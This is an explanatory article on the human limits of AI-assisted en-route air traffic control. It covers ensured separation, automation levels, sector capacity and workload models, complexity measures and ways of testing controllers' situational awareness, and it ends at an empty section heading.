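# Controller workload, awareness and trust as limits on AI-assisted air traffic control

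## What a controller does, and where machines already help

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and moving in good order from one airport to another. They hold a licence, and pilots must follow their instructions. Some work in airport towers. Others, called en-route controllers, look after aircraft as they climb, cruise and descend between airports, and much of the research on automating the job concerns them.

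That research is more than fifty years old. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) attributed the pressure for automation to the availability of the technology itself and to a desire to improve safety and efficiency and support the controller. The newest proposals use artificial intelligence, meaning software that works out an instruction for an aircraft and either suggests it to the controller or issues it. All but the most extreme keep a human in charge, so their value depends on how much traffic that person can handle, how well they understand it, and whether they can judge a machine's suggestion in the few seconds available.

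### One aircraft through a sector

The world's airspace consists of regions, each managed by an air navigation service provider such as NATS in the United Kingdom. The provider splits its region into sectors, blocks of airspace with boundaries on the map and a floor or ceiling. In the two British operations rooms described in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), controllers belong to a watch, a group that regularly works the same shifts. During a shift, one may control the aircraft in a sector while another, the planner, works with the controllers to coordinate traffic between neighbouring sectors. Traffic differs so much from sector to sector that controllers must train and qualify on each one before controlling it.

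A provider with too much traffic can make its sectors smaller, but only up to a point. Smaller sectors mean more boundaries and more agreements across them. The National Research Council pointed out in *Flight to the Future* (1997) that each aircraft also spends less time with each controller, who then has less time to build a picture of the traffic.

Before a flight such as BAW123 enters a sector, that sector and the one it is leaving agree where it will cross the boundary and at what level, say flight level 280 (flight levels count hundreds of feet, so roughly 28,000 feet). The sector makes a similar agreement with the next one for the flight's exit, say at flight level 340. Controllers call this coordination, and every aircraft needs it when entering and leaving a sector.

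BAW123 therefore has to climb 6,000 feet. Another aircraft, AEU666, is cruising at flight level 320 on a track that crosses its path. In much en-route airspace, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, distances known as the separation minima. If BAW123 climbs straight through level 320 as AEU666 crosses, the two may be closer than both minima. A predicted loss of separation like this, which will happen unless someone acts, is called a conflict.

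The controller spots the conflict on the radar display or in the flight data and clears BAW123 to climb only to flight level 310. The pilot reads the clearance back over the radio, and the controller listens so that a misheard level can be caught before the aircraft flies to it. The controller then watches the climb to check that the aircraft stops at 310. Once AEU666 has passed, the controller clears BAW123 to climb to 340. Near the boundary, the controller tells the pilot to change to the next sector's frequency, and that sector takes responsibility for the aircraft. If the second climb had come too late, the two sectors would have had to agree on a new exit level.

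None of these steps is hard alone, but it is hard to do them for many aircraft at once, when each aircraft is at a different stage and affects what the others may do.

### Ensured separation

The two call signs come from a training example in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The levels are illustrative. The example shows a rule that NATS teaches its trainees from the start. They must keep aircraft apart by the minima, and control them so that the minima will still hold if they give no further instructions.

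Suppose the controller had cleared BAW123 directly to level 340, expecting it to be well above AEU666 by the time their tracks crossed. On most days the two aircraft would pass with room to spare. But BAW123 might be heavy and climb slowly, its pilot might take half a minute to begin, or the wind might bring AEU666 to the crossing early. The controller would then have to notice the problem, find the radio frequency free and give a second instruction in time to keep the aircraft apart.

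The clearance to level 310 ensures separation however fast BAW123 climbs, and even if the radio fails. If both pilots follow the last clearance they received, BAW123 levels off at 310, the other aircraft stays at 320, and 1,000 feet remain between them. In the other version, the aircraft would have stayed separated only by chance.

This solution keeps BAW123 lower than its crew would like for some minutes, and the controller has to remember to come back to it. In an alternative from the same training material, the controller turns AEU666 to pass behind BAW123, which lets BAW123 climb without a stop but lengthens AEU666's flight. Much of a controller's skill lies in choosing between such solutions while good ones are still available.

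A simulator can automatically count the losses of separation a program causes, but that count misses cases where aircraft stayed apart only by chance. Instructors who watched two experimental agents, Hawk and Falcon, failed both on safety for leaving separation to chance too often, even though neither had let any aircraft come too close.

### From alerts to agents

Alerts are the most basic form of machine help. A short-term alert projects the current tracks of two aircraft a couple of minutes ahead and warns the controller if the projected tracks come too close. It is a last ground-based safeguard and does not include a way to resolve the conflict.

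Trajectory prediction software gives earlier warning of conflicts by calculating where each aircraft will be some minutes from now. It combines the aircraft's position, route and cleared level with a model of how that type climbs and descends, then compares the predictions for every pair of aircraft. The tools that Procter and Rouncefield saw in use for upper airspace detect conflicts from the clearances that controllers have issued, so the quality of the warnings depends on the record of those clearances. If a controller speaks an instruction but does not enter it, the software keeps calculating with the old one. Even so, Procter and Rouncefield conclude that controllers could not manage current levels of traffic without tools of this general kind.

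A resolution advisory goes beyond detecting a conflict and proposes a clearance that would remove it. (Pilots use the same term for something different, the climb or descend command from the onboard collision-avoidance system.) Such advice is hard to compute partly because there are so many possible clearances. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees and that an aircraft may have some twenty levels to choose from. That makes about 1,400 combinations of heading and level for one aircraft, and about two million for a pair. Most of these are useless, and many that do resolve the conflict would look bizarre to a controller.

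An agent, finally, can issue the clearances itself while a controller supervises. Kent and colleagues are developing one, called Mallard, which so far works only in simulation. It reduces the two million combinations by assuming an airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes, so that it chooses among lanes and levels instead of free headings. Its cycle repeats every few seconds:

1. It draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector and for those due within 15 minutes.
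2. It simulates the next hour, with normal flying, with different winds and with pilots who respond late. It also simulates a 15-minute loss of communication in which every aircraft carries on with its last clearance.
3. Where the simulation shows a conflict, it tries a standard manoeuvre from a list compiled with controllers' help, then simulates the whole sector again in case the cure has caused a new conflict elsewhere.
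4. Once a plan passes, it issues each clearance when the aircraft reach a suitable position relative to each other, and not at a fixed time.

The simulated loss of communication in step 2 is close to a computable version of ensured separation. It is not yet clear how well it works, because Kent and colleagues report only walkthroughs with British controllers and first tests in simplified traffic.

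### Types and levels of automation

An influential scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranks such tools on ten levels, from manual to automatic. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead used a separate scale for each of four functions that a machine can take over: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A designer can automate each function a little or a lot, independently of the others.

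In a sector, radar processing is acquisition, trajectory prediction and conflict detection are analysis, a resolution advisory is decision selection, and sending the clearance to the aircraft is implementation. En-route control is now heavily automated in acquisition and analysis but hardly at all in choosing a clearance, so no single level of automation describes air traffic control. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can burden them with new coordination, so giving a function to a machine does not simply remove it from the human's work.

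Regulators need categories they can attach requirements to. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classified machine-learning systems by how much authority the human user keeps. The examples in the last column illustrate the classes for a sector and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the machine does | Authority of the human | Example in a sector |
|---|---|---|---|
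| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | A display of predicted conflicts |
| 1B | Supports the choice of an action | Full | A proposed clearance |
| 2A | Carries out actions automatically, as the human directs | Full | Software transmits the clearance that the controller chose |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | An agent handles some aircraft and the controller can step in at any point |
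| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | An agent runs the sector and calls a controller when it meets trouble |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | No controller |

Under the rules behind the table, a system receives one fixed level, the highest it can reach, so a tool that only advised by day but controlled traffic by night would carry the night-time level throughout. The boundary between 2B and 3A depends on whether the human can intervene in every decision or action, or can override the machine only when safety requires it. This boundary is less clear when a controller has the right to stop any clearance but would have to check dozens to know which one to stop.

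EASA is still revising the classification. A proposed new issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds guidance on Level 3 and extends the scope to symbolic AI and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The March 2024 issue covered only systems that learn from data, so it excluded agents built on hand-written rules. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for automated information work that has no link to decisions.

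### What is in use in late 2026

Carvell and colleagues stated in January 2026 that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. They wrote that existing tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". This is slightly too strong if one counts arrival managers, which calculate a landing order and the delay that each flight should absorb. That is a kind of advice, though it leaves the clearance to the controller. The claim seems right for the conflict between BAW123 and AEU666, and later developments have not overturned it.

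The nearest candidate is ARGOS, under development at the Maastricht centre of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system is meant to show the controller the set of conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones. Under certain conditions, such as night traffic, it would carry them out itself. Carvell and colleagues described it as a prototype built on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and not yet in operation. It was probably still a prototype in the summer of 2026, since EUROCONTROL's contract notice *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) has a signature date of 23 July.

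Other tools of 2026 either serve people other than controllers or are still in development. The US Federal Aviation Administration took its SMART software nationwide on 10 November, according to iAfrica's *FAA’s New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop*. SMART advises the traffic managers who regulate flows, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart, its maker told reporters in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Singapore's civil aviation authority is developing a countdown clock that shows tower controllers when the next aircraft may safely take off behind the last. Controllers now work out the required gap themselves, and The Straits Times' *New AI tool being developed to automate air traffic control services* reports that it ranges from 60 to 180 seconds across 49 combinations of aircraft type. The German Aerospace Center's "digital controller" goes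 further, performing selected tasks on its own and coordinating with a human controller on who does what, but Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* describes tests only in simulation.

Regulation is one reason for the slow pace. Under its March 2024 guidance, EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components in air traffic software at the two most demanding assurance levels, which it reserves for the most safety-critical functions.

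### Who decides, and who watches

Procter and Rouncefield expect operations rooms to use agents in one of two ways. In one, the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects clearances the machine recommends. In the other, the machine runs the sector, and the controller supervises it and intervenes when its choice seems wrong.

Machines that advise and machines that control differ in what happens when the human controller does nothing. If the machine only advises, BAW123 stays at level 280 until somebody clears it to climb, but if the machine controls, BAW123 climbs unless the controller intervenes. A mistaken advisory can therefore do harm only if a human acts on it, while a controlling machine's mistake can do harm unless a human notices and stops it. When a conflict is unresolved, however, doing nothing is itself dangerous, even if the machine only advises.

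The *Automation roadmap* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that coordinates Europe's air traffic research, makes a similar distinction under different names. A human "director" evaluates the machine's best solution, improves it where necessary and has the final say. A "supervisor" decides which aircraft the automation should guide, oversees it and can override it. The roadmap's level numbers do not match EASA's. It places the director at level 2, but EASA would class a machine that only proposes a solution as Level 1B.

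Real systems may mix the two arrangements. ARGOS would advise in busy periods and control in quiet ones, and the German digital controller divides the work by task. A controller working with such a system would change roles during a shift, perhaps several times, and would always have to know which aircraft were waiting for a human decision.

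## Workload and the number of aircraft one controller can handle

Research on controllers distinguishes task load from workload. Task load is what the traffic demands, and an observer can measure it by counting the aircraft in the sector, the conflicts and the clearances. Workload is the effort a particular controller needs to meet those demands at a particular moment. Fifteen aircraft are the same task load for a newly qualified controller as for one with twenty years on the sector, but their workloads probably differ.

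Providers limit traffic by counting aircraft, which regulates task load, but they want to prevent controllers from falling behind, and that depends on workload. In *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Mogford, Guttman and colleagues (1995) described how the effect of task load on workload varies with the quality of the equipment, differences between individuals, and the strategies controllers use. Any figure for how many aircraft one controller can handle therefore depends on assumptions about all of these, which are often unstated.

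### Measuring workload

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which despite its name measures workload rather than task load. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and those choices weight the final score. The questionnaire is inexpensive and suits almost any job. But controllers fill it in after the traffic has gone, and because one score covers the whole session, two frantic minutes in a quiet half hour may barely change it.

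Ratings taken during the task can record such peaks. In a method Earl Stein tested in 1985, controllers rate their workload every minute by pressing one of ten buttons, from low to high. Mogford and colleagues report that ten controllers did this through one-hour simulations without working noticeably worse. Four features of the traffic together predicted the ratings well, with a multiple correlation of 0.85. The strongest predictor was how tightly the aircraft clustered in a small part of the sector.

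These ratings also have weaknesses. Two controllers may rate the same workload differently, one giving it a six and the other an eight. Responding to the prompt adds a small task even when the controller is busiest. If a controller is too busy to answer, the data are missing for the period when workload was highest. Controllers can rate traffic only once they are working it, so the ratings cannot warn of an overload two hours ahead.

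Physiological measures don't require controllers to answer questions. A common one is heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress. In *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*, Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026) combined this measure with questionnaires at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, where 17 controllers worked simulated traffic on sectors they were qualified for and on others they were not. After each run, the controllers rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that they had to engage their mental resources strongly. The average was 2.79 for familiar sectors, and 3.47 and 4.06 for two groups of unfamiliar ones, but heart-rate variability hardly changed.

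Hagl and colleagues treat the heart measure as a sign of stress and conclude that the controllers worked harder without becoming stressed. That may be right, since effort and stress are different. But with only 17 people, the study could have missed a real change in the heart measure. The heart data alone would not have shown that the unfamiliar sectors were harder.

### How a sector gets its limit

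If separation were the only constraint, each aircraft would need about 30 cubic nautical miles of airspace. In *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, Welch, Andrews and colleagues counted aircraft in the high-altitude sectors of a large region covering the north-eastern United States and found one aircraft per 2,700 cubic nautical miles at the busiest moment. Moving aircraft could never pack as tightly as the first figure implies, but a roughly ninetyfold difference leaves little doubt that controllers reach their limit long before the airspace is full.

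Traffic managers use two counts to keep a sector within its limit. An entry count is the number of flights that enter the sector in a given period, often an hour. An occupancy count is the number inside at one moment or within a short window. Average occupancy equals the entry rate multiplied by the average time a flight spends in the sector.

Welch and colleagues cite an estimate of 54 aircraft an hour for one busy European sector. At that rate, an average of 18 aircraft are in the sector at once if each takes 20 minutes to cross, and 9 if each takes 10 minutes. The controller has twice as many aircraft to watch in the first case, even though the hourly count is the same. The hourly count also doesn't show whether aircraft enter in a steady stream or in a rush in the first fifteen minutes.

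The FAA's limit is the Monitor Alert value, an occupancy count above which software warns traffic managers of a possible overload. The FAA calculates it only from the average time flights take to cross the sector (Welch, 2015, *En Route Sector Capacity Model*). Each flight requires some work from the controller when it enters and leaves, so longer crossing times make this work less frequent and leave room for more aircraft. Because this reasoning would give very large sectors an unrealistically high limit, the FAA caps the value at a nominal 18 aircraft. Managers can adjust it for local conditions, up to 21.

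In practice the thresholds varied little. Welch and colleagues found that 15 or 16 aircraft was the most common threshold for sectors of every size in the north-eastern United States. No controller could manage 16 aircraft in a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles, where traffic would be more than ten times as dense as in an average sector. The threshold worked as an alarm because small sectors rarely came near it.

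British centres forecast the complexity of traffic as well as the number of aircraft. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes NATS's Traffic Load Prediction Device, which shows the expected number of aircraft in each sector up to four hours ahead. It plots a line for complexity over this count, calculated as a weighted sum of factors such as how many aircraft are climbing, descending or unusually slow. Experts set the weights for each sector and add fixed amounts for known trouble spots.

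### The workload equation

To work out a capacity from the sector itself, Welch and colleagues, a team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, added up the controller's time. They divided the work into four kinds:

- Background work, such as setting up displays and reading weather forecasts, takes the same time however many aircraft there are.
- Transition work comes once with each flight, when the controller accepts it and plans its route.
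- Recurring work comes round again for as long as the aircraft stays, and includes scanning the traffic and checking that aircraft do as instructed.
- Conflict work means finding a conflict, resolving it and putting the aircraft back on their routes.

With somewhat simplified symbols, the fraction of the controller's time that all this takes is

G = b + tN/T + rN/P + cBN(N + 1)/Q

where N is the average number of aircraft in the sector. The other symbols, with values for a typical American high-altitude sector, are as follows.

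| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Share of time for background work | 0.10 |
| t | Transition work per flight | 15 seconds |
| T | Time a flight spends in the sector | 1,200 seconds |
| r | Recurring work each time it comes round | 2 seconds |
| P | Interval between recurring tasks for one aircraft | 300 seconds |
| c | Work per conflict | 50 seconds |
| B | Airspace term in the conflict rate | 1,014 cubic nautical miles an hour |
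| Q | Volume of the sector | 10,000 cubic nautical miles |

Transition and recurring work grow in proportion to N. Conflict work grows faster because every new aircraft may meet any of those already there, so the number of possible pairs rises roughly with the square of the count. (The formula has N + 1 because the count fluctuates at random around its average, and busy moments produce more than their share of conflicts.)

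B is half the volume that a box around an aircraft sweeps through in an hour at 440 knots, the average speed at which Welch and colleagues assumed aircraft approach each other. The box reaches 7 nautical miles to either side of the aircraft and 1,000 feet above and below it, and another aircraft entering it counts as a conflict. Halving the volume avoids counting the same pair twice.

With 16 aircraft, the formula gives 1,014 × 16 × 17 / 10,000, or between 27 and 28 conflicts an hour. At 50 seconds each, they take 38% of the controller's time. The table gives the other components, rounded to whole percentages.

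| Aircraft | Background | Transition | Recurring | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 38% | 79% |
| 19 | 10% | 24% | 13% | 54% | 100% |

Welch and colleagues set the limit at 80% of the controller's time. In D. K. Schmidt's simulations from the 1970s, controllers who were busy that much of the time said the sector had reached its maximum. Putting G = 0.8 into the equation and solving for N gives 16.2, so the capacity is 16 aircraft.

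If a machine handled every conflict without adding to the controller's work, the last term would drop out, leaving 0.8 = 0.10 + 0.0192N, and the capacity would rise to 36. A tool that only halved the time per conflict would raise it to 20, ignoring the time the controller needs to check the tool's advice, so most of the gain depends on removing the conflict work entirely.

Some researchers put the limit nearer 70% of the controller's time, which lowers the original 16 aircraft to 14. Capacity also depends on the sector's shape. For the same volume, Welch and colleagues calculate about 13 aircraft in a square sector and 16 in one four times as long as it is wide, because flights along the long sector spend more time in it. They also find that capacity grows only with about the square root of volume, so cutting a sector in half leaves each half with roughly 70% of the original capacity. Together,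 the two halves can handle some 40% more traffic but need twice as many controllers.

Welch and colleagues compared the calculated capacities with the busiest five minutes in each of 455 sectors over three clear-weather weekdays. Only ten sectors exceeded their calculated capacity, and only two of those by more than two aircraft. This gives limited support to the calculated capacities, because the team had adjusted the task times to fit those same peaks, and most sectors had too little traffic to come near any limit.

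### A later fit and a different answer

Further work on the model changed its practical lesson. Welch took the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the twenty continental en-route centres and removed unusual sectors, which left 8,922 daily peak aircraft counts. He also let recurring work increase with the share of aircraft climbing or descending, since controllers have to watch and talk to those more. A computer then searched 2.56 million combinations of task times for the one that best fitted the upper edge of the observed counts.

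In the new fit, the average sector has a capacity of 17.5 aircraft, close to the 16 in the earlier example, but the mix of work is quite different. Recurring work is about five times as large as either conflict work or the work of handing aircraft from sector to sector, so conflicts account for only about a seventh of the total. Without conflicts, capacity would rise to only about 20 aircraft, compared with 36 in the earlier example. Conflict work is the largest share only in very small sectors, below about 2,000 cubic nautical miles, that are nearly full.

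The later result is the better guide because it rests on far more data, and conflicts and handoffs were also minor in all 38 of the runner-up combinations closest to the best one. But its figure of 3.2 seconds for all the work of taking over an aircraft and passing it on is oddly low. That is hardly long enough for the pilot's first radio call, and Schmidt had measured 28 to 46 seconds in his simulations. The search may have counted some of this work as recurring, because both kinds of work grow with the number of aircraft and peak counts alone do not separate them cleanly.

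The boundary between recurring and conflict work is also unclear. In the earlier paper, recurring tasks include planning to keep aircraft apart and monitoring whether they follow their clearances. So when a controller stops BAW123 at level 310 well before it meets AEU666, much of the effort may count as recurring work and be left out of the conflict term. An advisory that dealt only with conflicts already on the display would not reduce this work.

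Welch concluded that automation should help with monitoring, vectoring (steering aircraft by headings) and spacing. He also considered an extreme case, a long tube of airspace in which every aircraft cruises level, so handoffs and conflicts are negligible. Each aircraft still takes 2.8% of the controller's time, and the capacity is 28 aircraft.

### The last few aircraft

In these equations, workload means time spent busy. Controllers' own ratings of their workload do not rise so smoothly. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center looked for the point at which traffic becomes unmanageable in *A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density*. Two working and two retired controllers took part, using advanced planning tools and a data link to every aircraft. The researchers added four aircraft whenever the group judged the traffic manageable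 and removed two when it was too much. The averages over the busiest ten minutes in each sector were as follows:

| Sector | Moderate workload | Maximum workload | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardmore | 17.2 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Wichita Falls | 15.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| Amarillo | not tested in the final runs | 21 | 23 |

In Ardmore, controllers went from moderate workload to unmanageable traffic with between five and six additional aircraft. In Wichita Falls, it took fewer than four, but this result is odd because controllers there reported moderate and maximum workload at nearly the same aircraft count. The number of clearances did not consistently rise with workload. In Ardmore, it rose between moderate and maximum traffic but hardly at all between maximum and unmanageable traffic, and in the other sectors it changed little.

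Before the final runs, the researchers asked the participants what they would call unmanageable. The participants agreed that it meant losing "the flick", their word for the picture and the plan that goes with it. One recalled being startled during training when he first noticed an aircraft that was already in the middle of his sector and heading for another aircraft, though the two happened to be at different levels.

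This was an informal test with four people who reached their verdicts together. Lee and colleagues found firmer evidence in a separate simulation, where controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. The ratings stayed low up to about 16 aircraft and climbed steeply between 16 and 22. An S-shaped curve fitted them better than a straight line or an exponential. But the data came from only four runs in one sector, so the figure of 16 may not apply elsewhere.

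Queueing theory gives a reason to expect a similar effect. When tasks arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is proportional to G/(1 − G), where G is again the share of time spent busy. A new task waits on average for the length of one task when the controller is 50% busy, four tasks at 80% and nine at 90%. Controllers do not take tasks strictly in order, so these figures will not apply exactly. But delay can also make a task bigger. If the clearance to stop a climb comes late, for example, the controller may have to turn both aircraft. In the worked example, adding three aircraft takes the controller from 79% busy to having no spare time.

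Based on their results, Lee and colleagues warned that if controllers testing a new automated tool report a comfortable workload at 14 aircraft, extrapolating linearly to 20 will probably make handling 20 look safer than it is.

### Counting complexity instead of aircraft

Ten aircraft following one another at the same level are easier to control than ten that converge. Researchers have tried since the 1960s to find a formula for this difficulty. Mogford and colleagues list dozens of factors that might contribute to it, including climbing traffic, a mix of fast and slow aircraft, crossing routes, military areas and crowded radio frequencies.

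Measures of sector complexity have had mixed results. At the FAA's Chicago centre, 97 controllers rated the factors that made their sectors difficult. An index built from the four highest-rated factors had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of separation errors in those sectors, compared with 0.44 for the FAA's standard complexity formula. But in an earlier study of 16 sectors, the number of aircraft per hour predicted controllers' own judgements better than an elaborate mathematical model did.

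The FAA's technical centre in New Jersey compared the two approaches in a simulation in late 2006 and early 2007. Twelve controllers worked a fictional sector in which traffic grew from 5 aircraft to as many as 50, and they stopped the run when they felt they could not manage any more. They rated their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes. A formula based on the aircraft count explained 65% of the variation in these ratings, while one with ten measures of complexity, such as density and differences in speed, explained 74%. Both formulas also accounted for staffing and whether controllers used voice or data link.

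The complexity score fitted the ratings modestly better than a simple aircraft count, but the comparison favoured it. The researchers picked its ten measures out of 52 because they matched these ratings, and a formula chosen that way will nearly always fit better than a simple count on the same data. The safety results are more informative. The sector's Monitor Alert value was 21 aircraft, and most controllers continued past it. No controller lost separation while the complexity score stayed below 4, even with about 24 aircraft. Losses began at 4, and many occurred at 5 and above. However, the test counted only approaches closer than 3 nautical miles, and the displays were new to the controllers.

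Henderson and colleagues tried a different measure, the number of clearances a controller is about to give. They used three months of traffic from 2019 in London Middle Sector, where most aircraft are climbing or descending, and took a snapshot every three minutes. From each snapshot, a neural network predicted how many heading, level and speed instructions the aircraft in the sector would receive in the next ten minutes. It treated the snapshot as a network of aircraft, linking those whose ranges of levels overlap because they might get in each other's way.

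On a week of new traffic, the network was wrong by 1.83 clearances on average. A simple rule that expects one clearance for every aircraft not yet cleared to its exit level was wrong by 3.44. But two standard statistical methods that looked at each aircraft on its own were wrong by 1.86 and 1.87, so including the links between aircraft improved accuracy very little on average. The network did better in the busiest snapshots, which Henderson and colleagues attribute to having trained it on more of them.

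Its more original use is to identify which aircraft cause the work. The program removes one aircraft from the snapshot and predicts again, and the drop in the number of clearances is that aircraft's score. Suppose BAW123 needs two clearances, one to level 310 and one to level 340, because AEU666 is in its way. Without AEU666, it needs only one. AEU666 therefore scores one, even though it receives no clearance itself. A supervisor or an instructor could learn things from these scores that an aircraft count would not show.

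Still, these scores measure task load, and Henderson and colleagues point out that a skilled controller may solve a hard problem with a few well-chosen clearances. They compared the scores with other indicators by eye over a four-hour period, but did not ask controllers how hard they had found the traffic. They intend the method for training and airspace design, not for live operations.

### When controllers change how they work

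All these formulas estimate workload from the traffic, as if each aircraft required a fixed amount of effort. The French psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio, who studied approach controllers in the 1970s, objected that controllers change their methods as traffic increases. They can give each aircraft its own route when there are few, but turn to standard routes and consider fewer details about each flight when there are more. In a 2007 review of workload models, Shayne Loft and colleagues argued more generally that controllers manage their workload by choosing what to attend to and how to solve a problem.

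Mogford and colleagues similarly concluded from the older studies they reviewed that controllers switch to more economical procedures as complexity rises. Some of these procedures involve giving more instructions. In a 1971 experiment, controllers tended to report less workload when they controlled an aircraft on the radar than when they only monitored one. The experimenter attributed this to controllers knowing where an aircraft will be for a while after they give it an instruction. Stopping BAW123 at level 310 adds to task load because it requires an extra clearance, but it may reduce workload because the controller doesn't have to watch a close crossing.

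Lee and colleagues also saw signs of such changes. One of their controllers did less display housekeeping in unmanageable traffic than in maximum traffic, making fewer label adjustments and fewer checks of planned routes, tasks that could presumably wait. Welch similarly set background work to zero in his later model, reasoning that controllers put off housekeeping during a peak. Doing the same in the first worked example raises the capacity from 16 to 17.

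Controllers may shorten their tasks when they are busy, which is a serious objection to using any single number for capacity. Task times measured in moderate traffic would then be too long for heavy traffic, and the equation would set the capacity too low. Times inferred from peak traffic, as in Welch's model, already include any shortcuts, but they describe controllers working as hard as they can and would be a poor guide to the pace a controller can keep up for an hour.

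The shortcuts also shift some of the burden to the airlines, because aircraft fly further on standard routes and the controller stops offering direct routes or better levels. Lee's participants said that "service goes out the window" in this way when a controller is close to the limit.

### What remains of the ceiling

A controller can therefore raise the limit but not remove it, because more efficient ways of working eventually run out and every aircraft still needs some attention. Hagl and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychological work, place the "red line" of overload at the point where people can no longer adjust their strategy to make up for demands beyond their capacity. This fits what happened at NASA better than a fixed number of aircraft does. Controllers there handled more and more traffic by working differently, until a few extra aircraft made them lose their mental picture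 of the traffic.

The number of aircraft one controller can handle depends partly on how long the peak lasts. Welch found that on one busy day in 2007 at the New York centre, few peaks above 13 aircraft lasted more than two minutes. His capacity figures describe what an experienced team can handle in such a short peak under good conditions. A sensible limit for steady traffic would be lower, but not as low as possible, because attention can also slip when there is too little to do.

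How much traffic a controller can handle also depends on the controller. The Maastricht study tested a tool that would let supervisors assign controllers to sectors for which they hold no formal qualification. The tool uses radar recordings and training records to calculate how demanding each controller's past traffic was, compares this with the sector's likely demand, and labels the controller "able" or "not able". Each participant worked two runs on familiar sectors and three on unfamiliar ones. The scenarios included bad weather, military activity and emergencies.

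The controllers rated their situational awareness lower in unfamiliar sectors. The ratings fell from 5.54 out of 6 to 4.39 in sectors the tool had classed them as able to work, and to 4.08 in those it had not. They were also less sure that they could have kept going for a normal working period, though no safety event in any run was the controllers' fault. Traffic differed between sectors, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, but the result is consistent with capacity depending on the particular pairing of controller and sector.

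The tool was less convincing, because none of the measures differed significantly between the "able" and "not able" runs. Hagl and colleagues suggest that its settings may have been too cautious. They also report that workload stayed within acceptable limits throughout, meaning on the favourable side of each scale. That is doubtful for mental effort, where the "not able" average of 4.06 is above the midpoint of 3.5. So far, software is better at estimating what a sector will demand than at predicting which controller will cope.

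In the operations room, people still largely make that judgement. The supervisors in the NASA test said part of their job was to notice when a controller was close to the threshold and bring help before one more request, perhaps only for a different level, overloaded the controller. They judged this by how the controller sat and spoke.

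## Situational awareness, and what happens when the machine does the work

The mental picture that controllers in the NASA tests were afraid of losing is called situational awareness. The usual definition comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels. People first perceive the things around them that matter, then understand what those things mean together, and finally project what will happen next.

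For BAW123, climbing towards the track of AEU666, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the controller knows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | BAW123 is climbing through level 295, and AEU666 is cruising at 320 | The controller has not noticed AEU666 entering the sector |
| Comprehension | The tracks cross, so BAW123 must stay at 310 until AEU666 has passed | The controller sees both aircraft but does not connect them |
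| Projection | AEU666 will be clear in three minutes, which leaves time for BAW123 to reach 340 before the boundary | The controller expects AEU666 to be clear a minute too early |

A controller can read every label correctly and still have a poor picture of the traffic. A poor picture doesn't always cause harm, as with the trainee who failed at the first level of awareness and was startled by an aircraft he hadn't noticed in his sector. Researchers therefore try to measure awareness separately from whether the traffic stayed safe.

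### Testing the picture

Endsley's own test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops a traffic simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The controller then marks on an empty map where the aircraft were and answers questions about them, such as what level BAW123 was passing or which aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted. The simulator records the true situation, so the experimenter can score each answer before restarting the traffic.

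SAGAT can cover many aircraft and all three levels of awareness, but it relies on controllers' memory. Controllers who can read an aircraft's flight level from its label at any time have little reason to memorise it, and may forget it but still understand the traffic situation. Questions about what will happen next avoid some of this problem, because the label does not usually contain the answer.

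Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the traffic keeps moving and the display stays visible. A prompt signals that a question is waiting, and the controller accepts it when ready. The question might be whether BAW123 or AEU666 will reach the crossing first. The delay before accepting gives some indication of workload, and the time taken to answer measures awareness. Controllers with a good picture of the traffic either know the answer or know where to look, while others have to search.

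SPAM gives controllers credit for information they look up on the screen instead of memorizing. But answering its questions is an extra task, and a question about a crossing may draw attention to a conflict the controller had missed.

In many studies, controllers simply rate their own awareness, as they did in the Maastricht study of unfamiliar sectors. This method is inexpensive and barely interrupts the work. However, controllers who have missed an aircraft do not know they have missed it, so they cannot lower their rating to account for it. The ratings probably reflect confidence as much as awareness.

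### Is it a real explanation?

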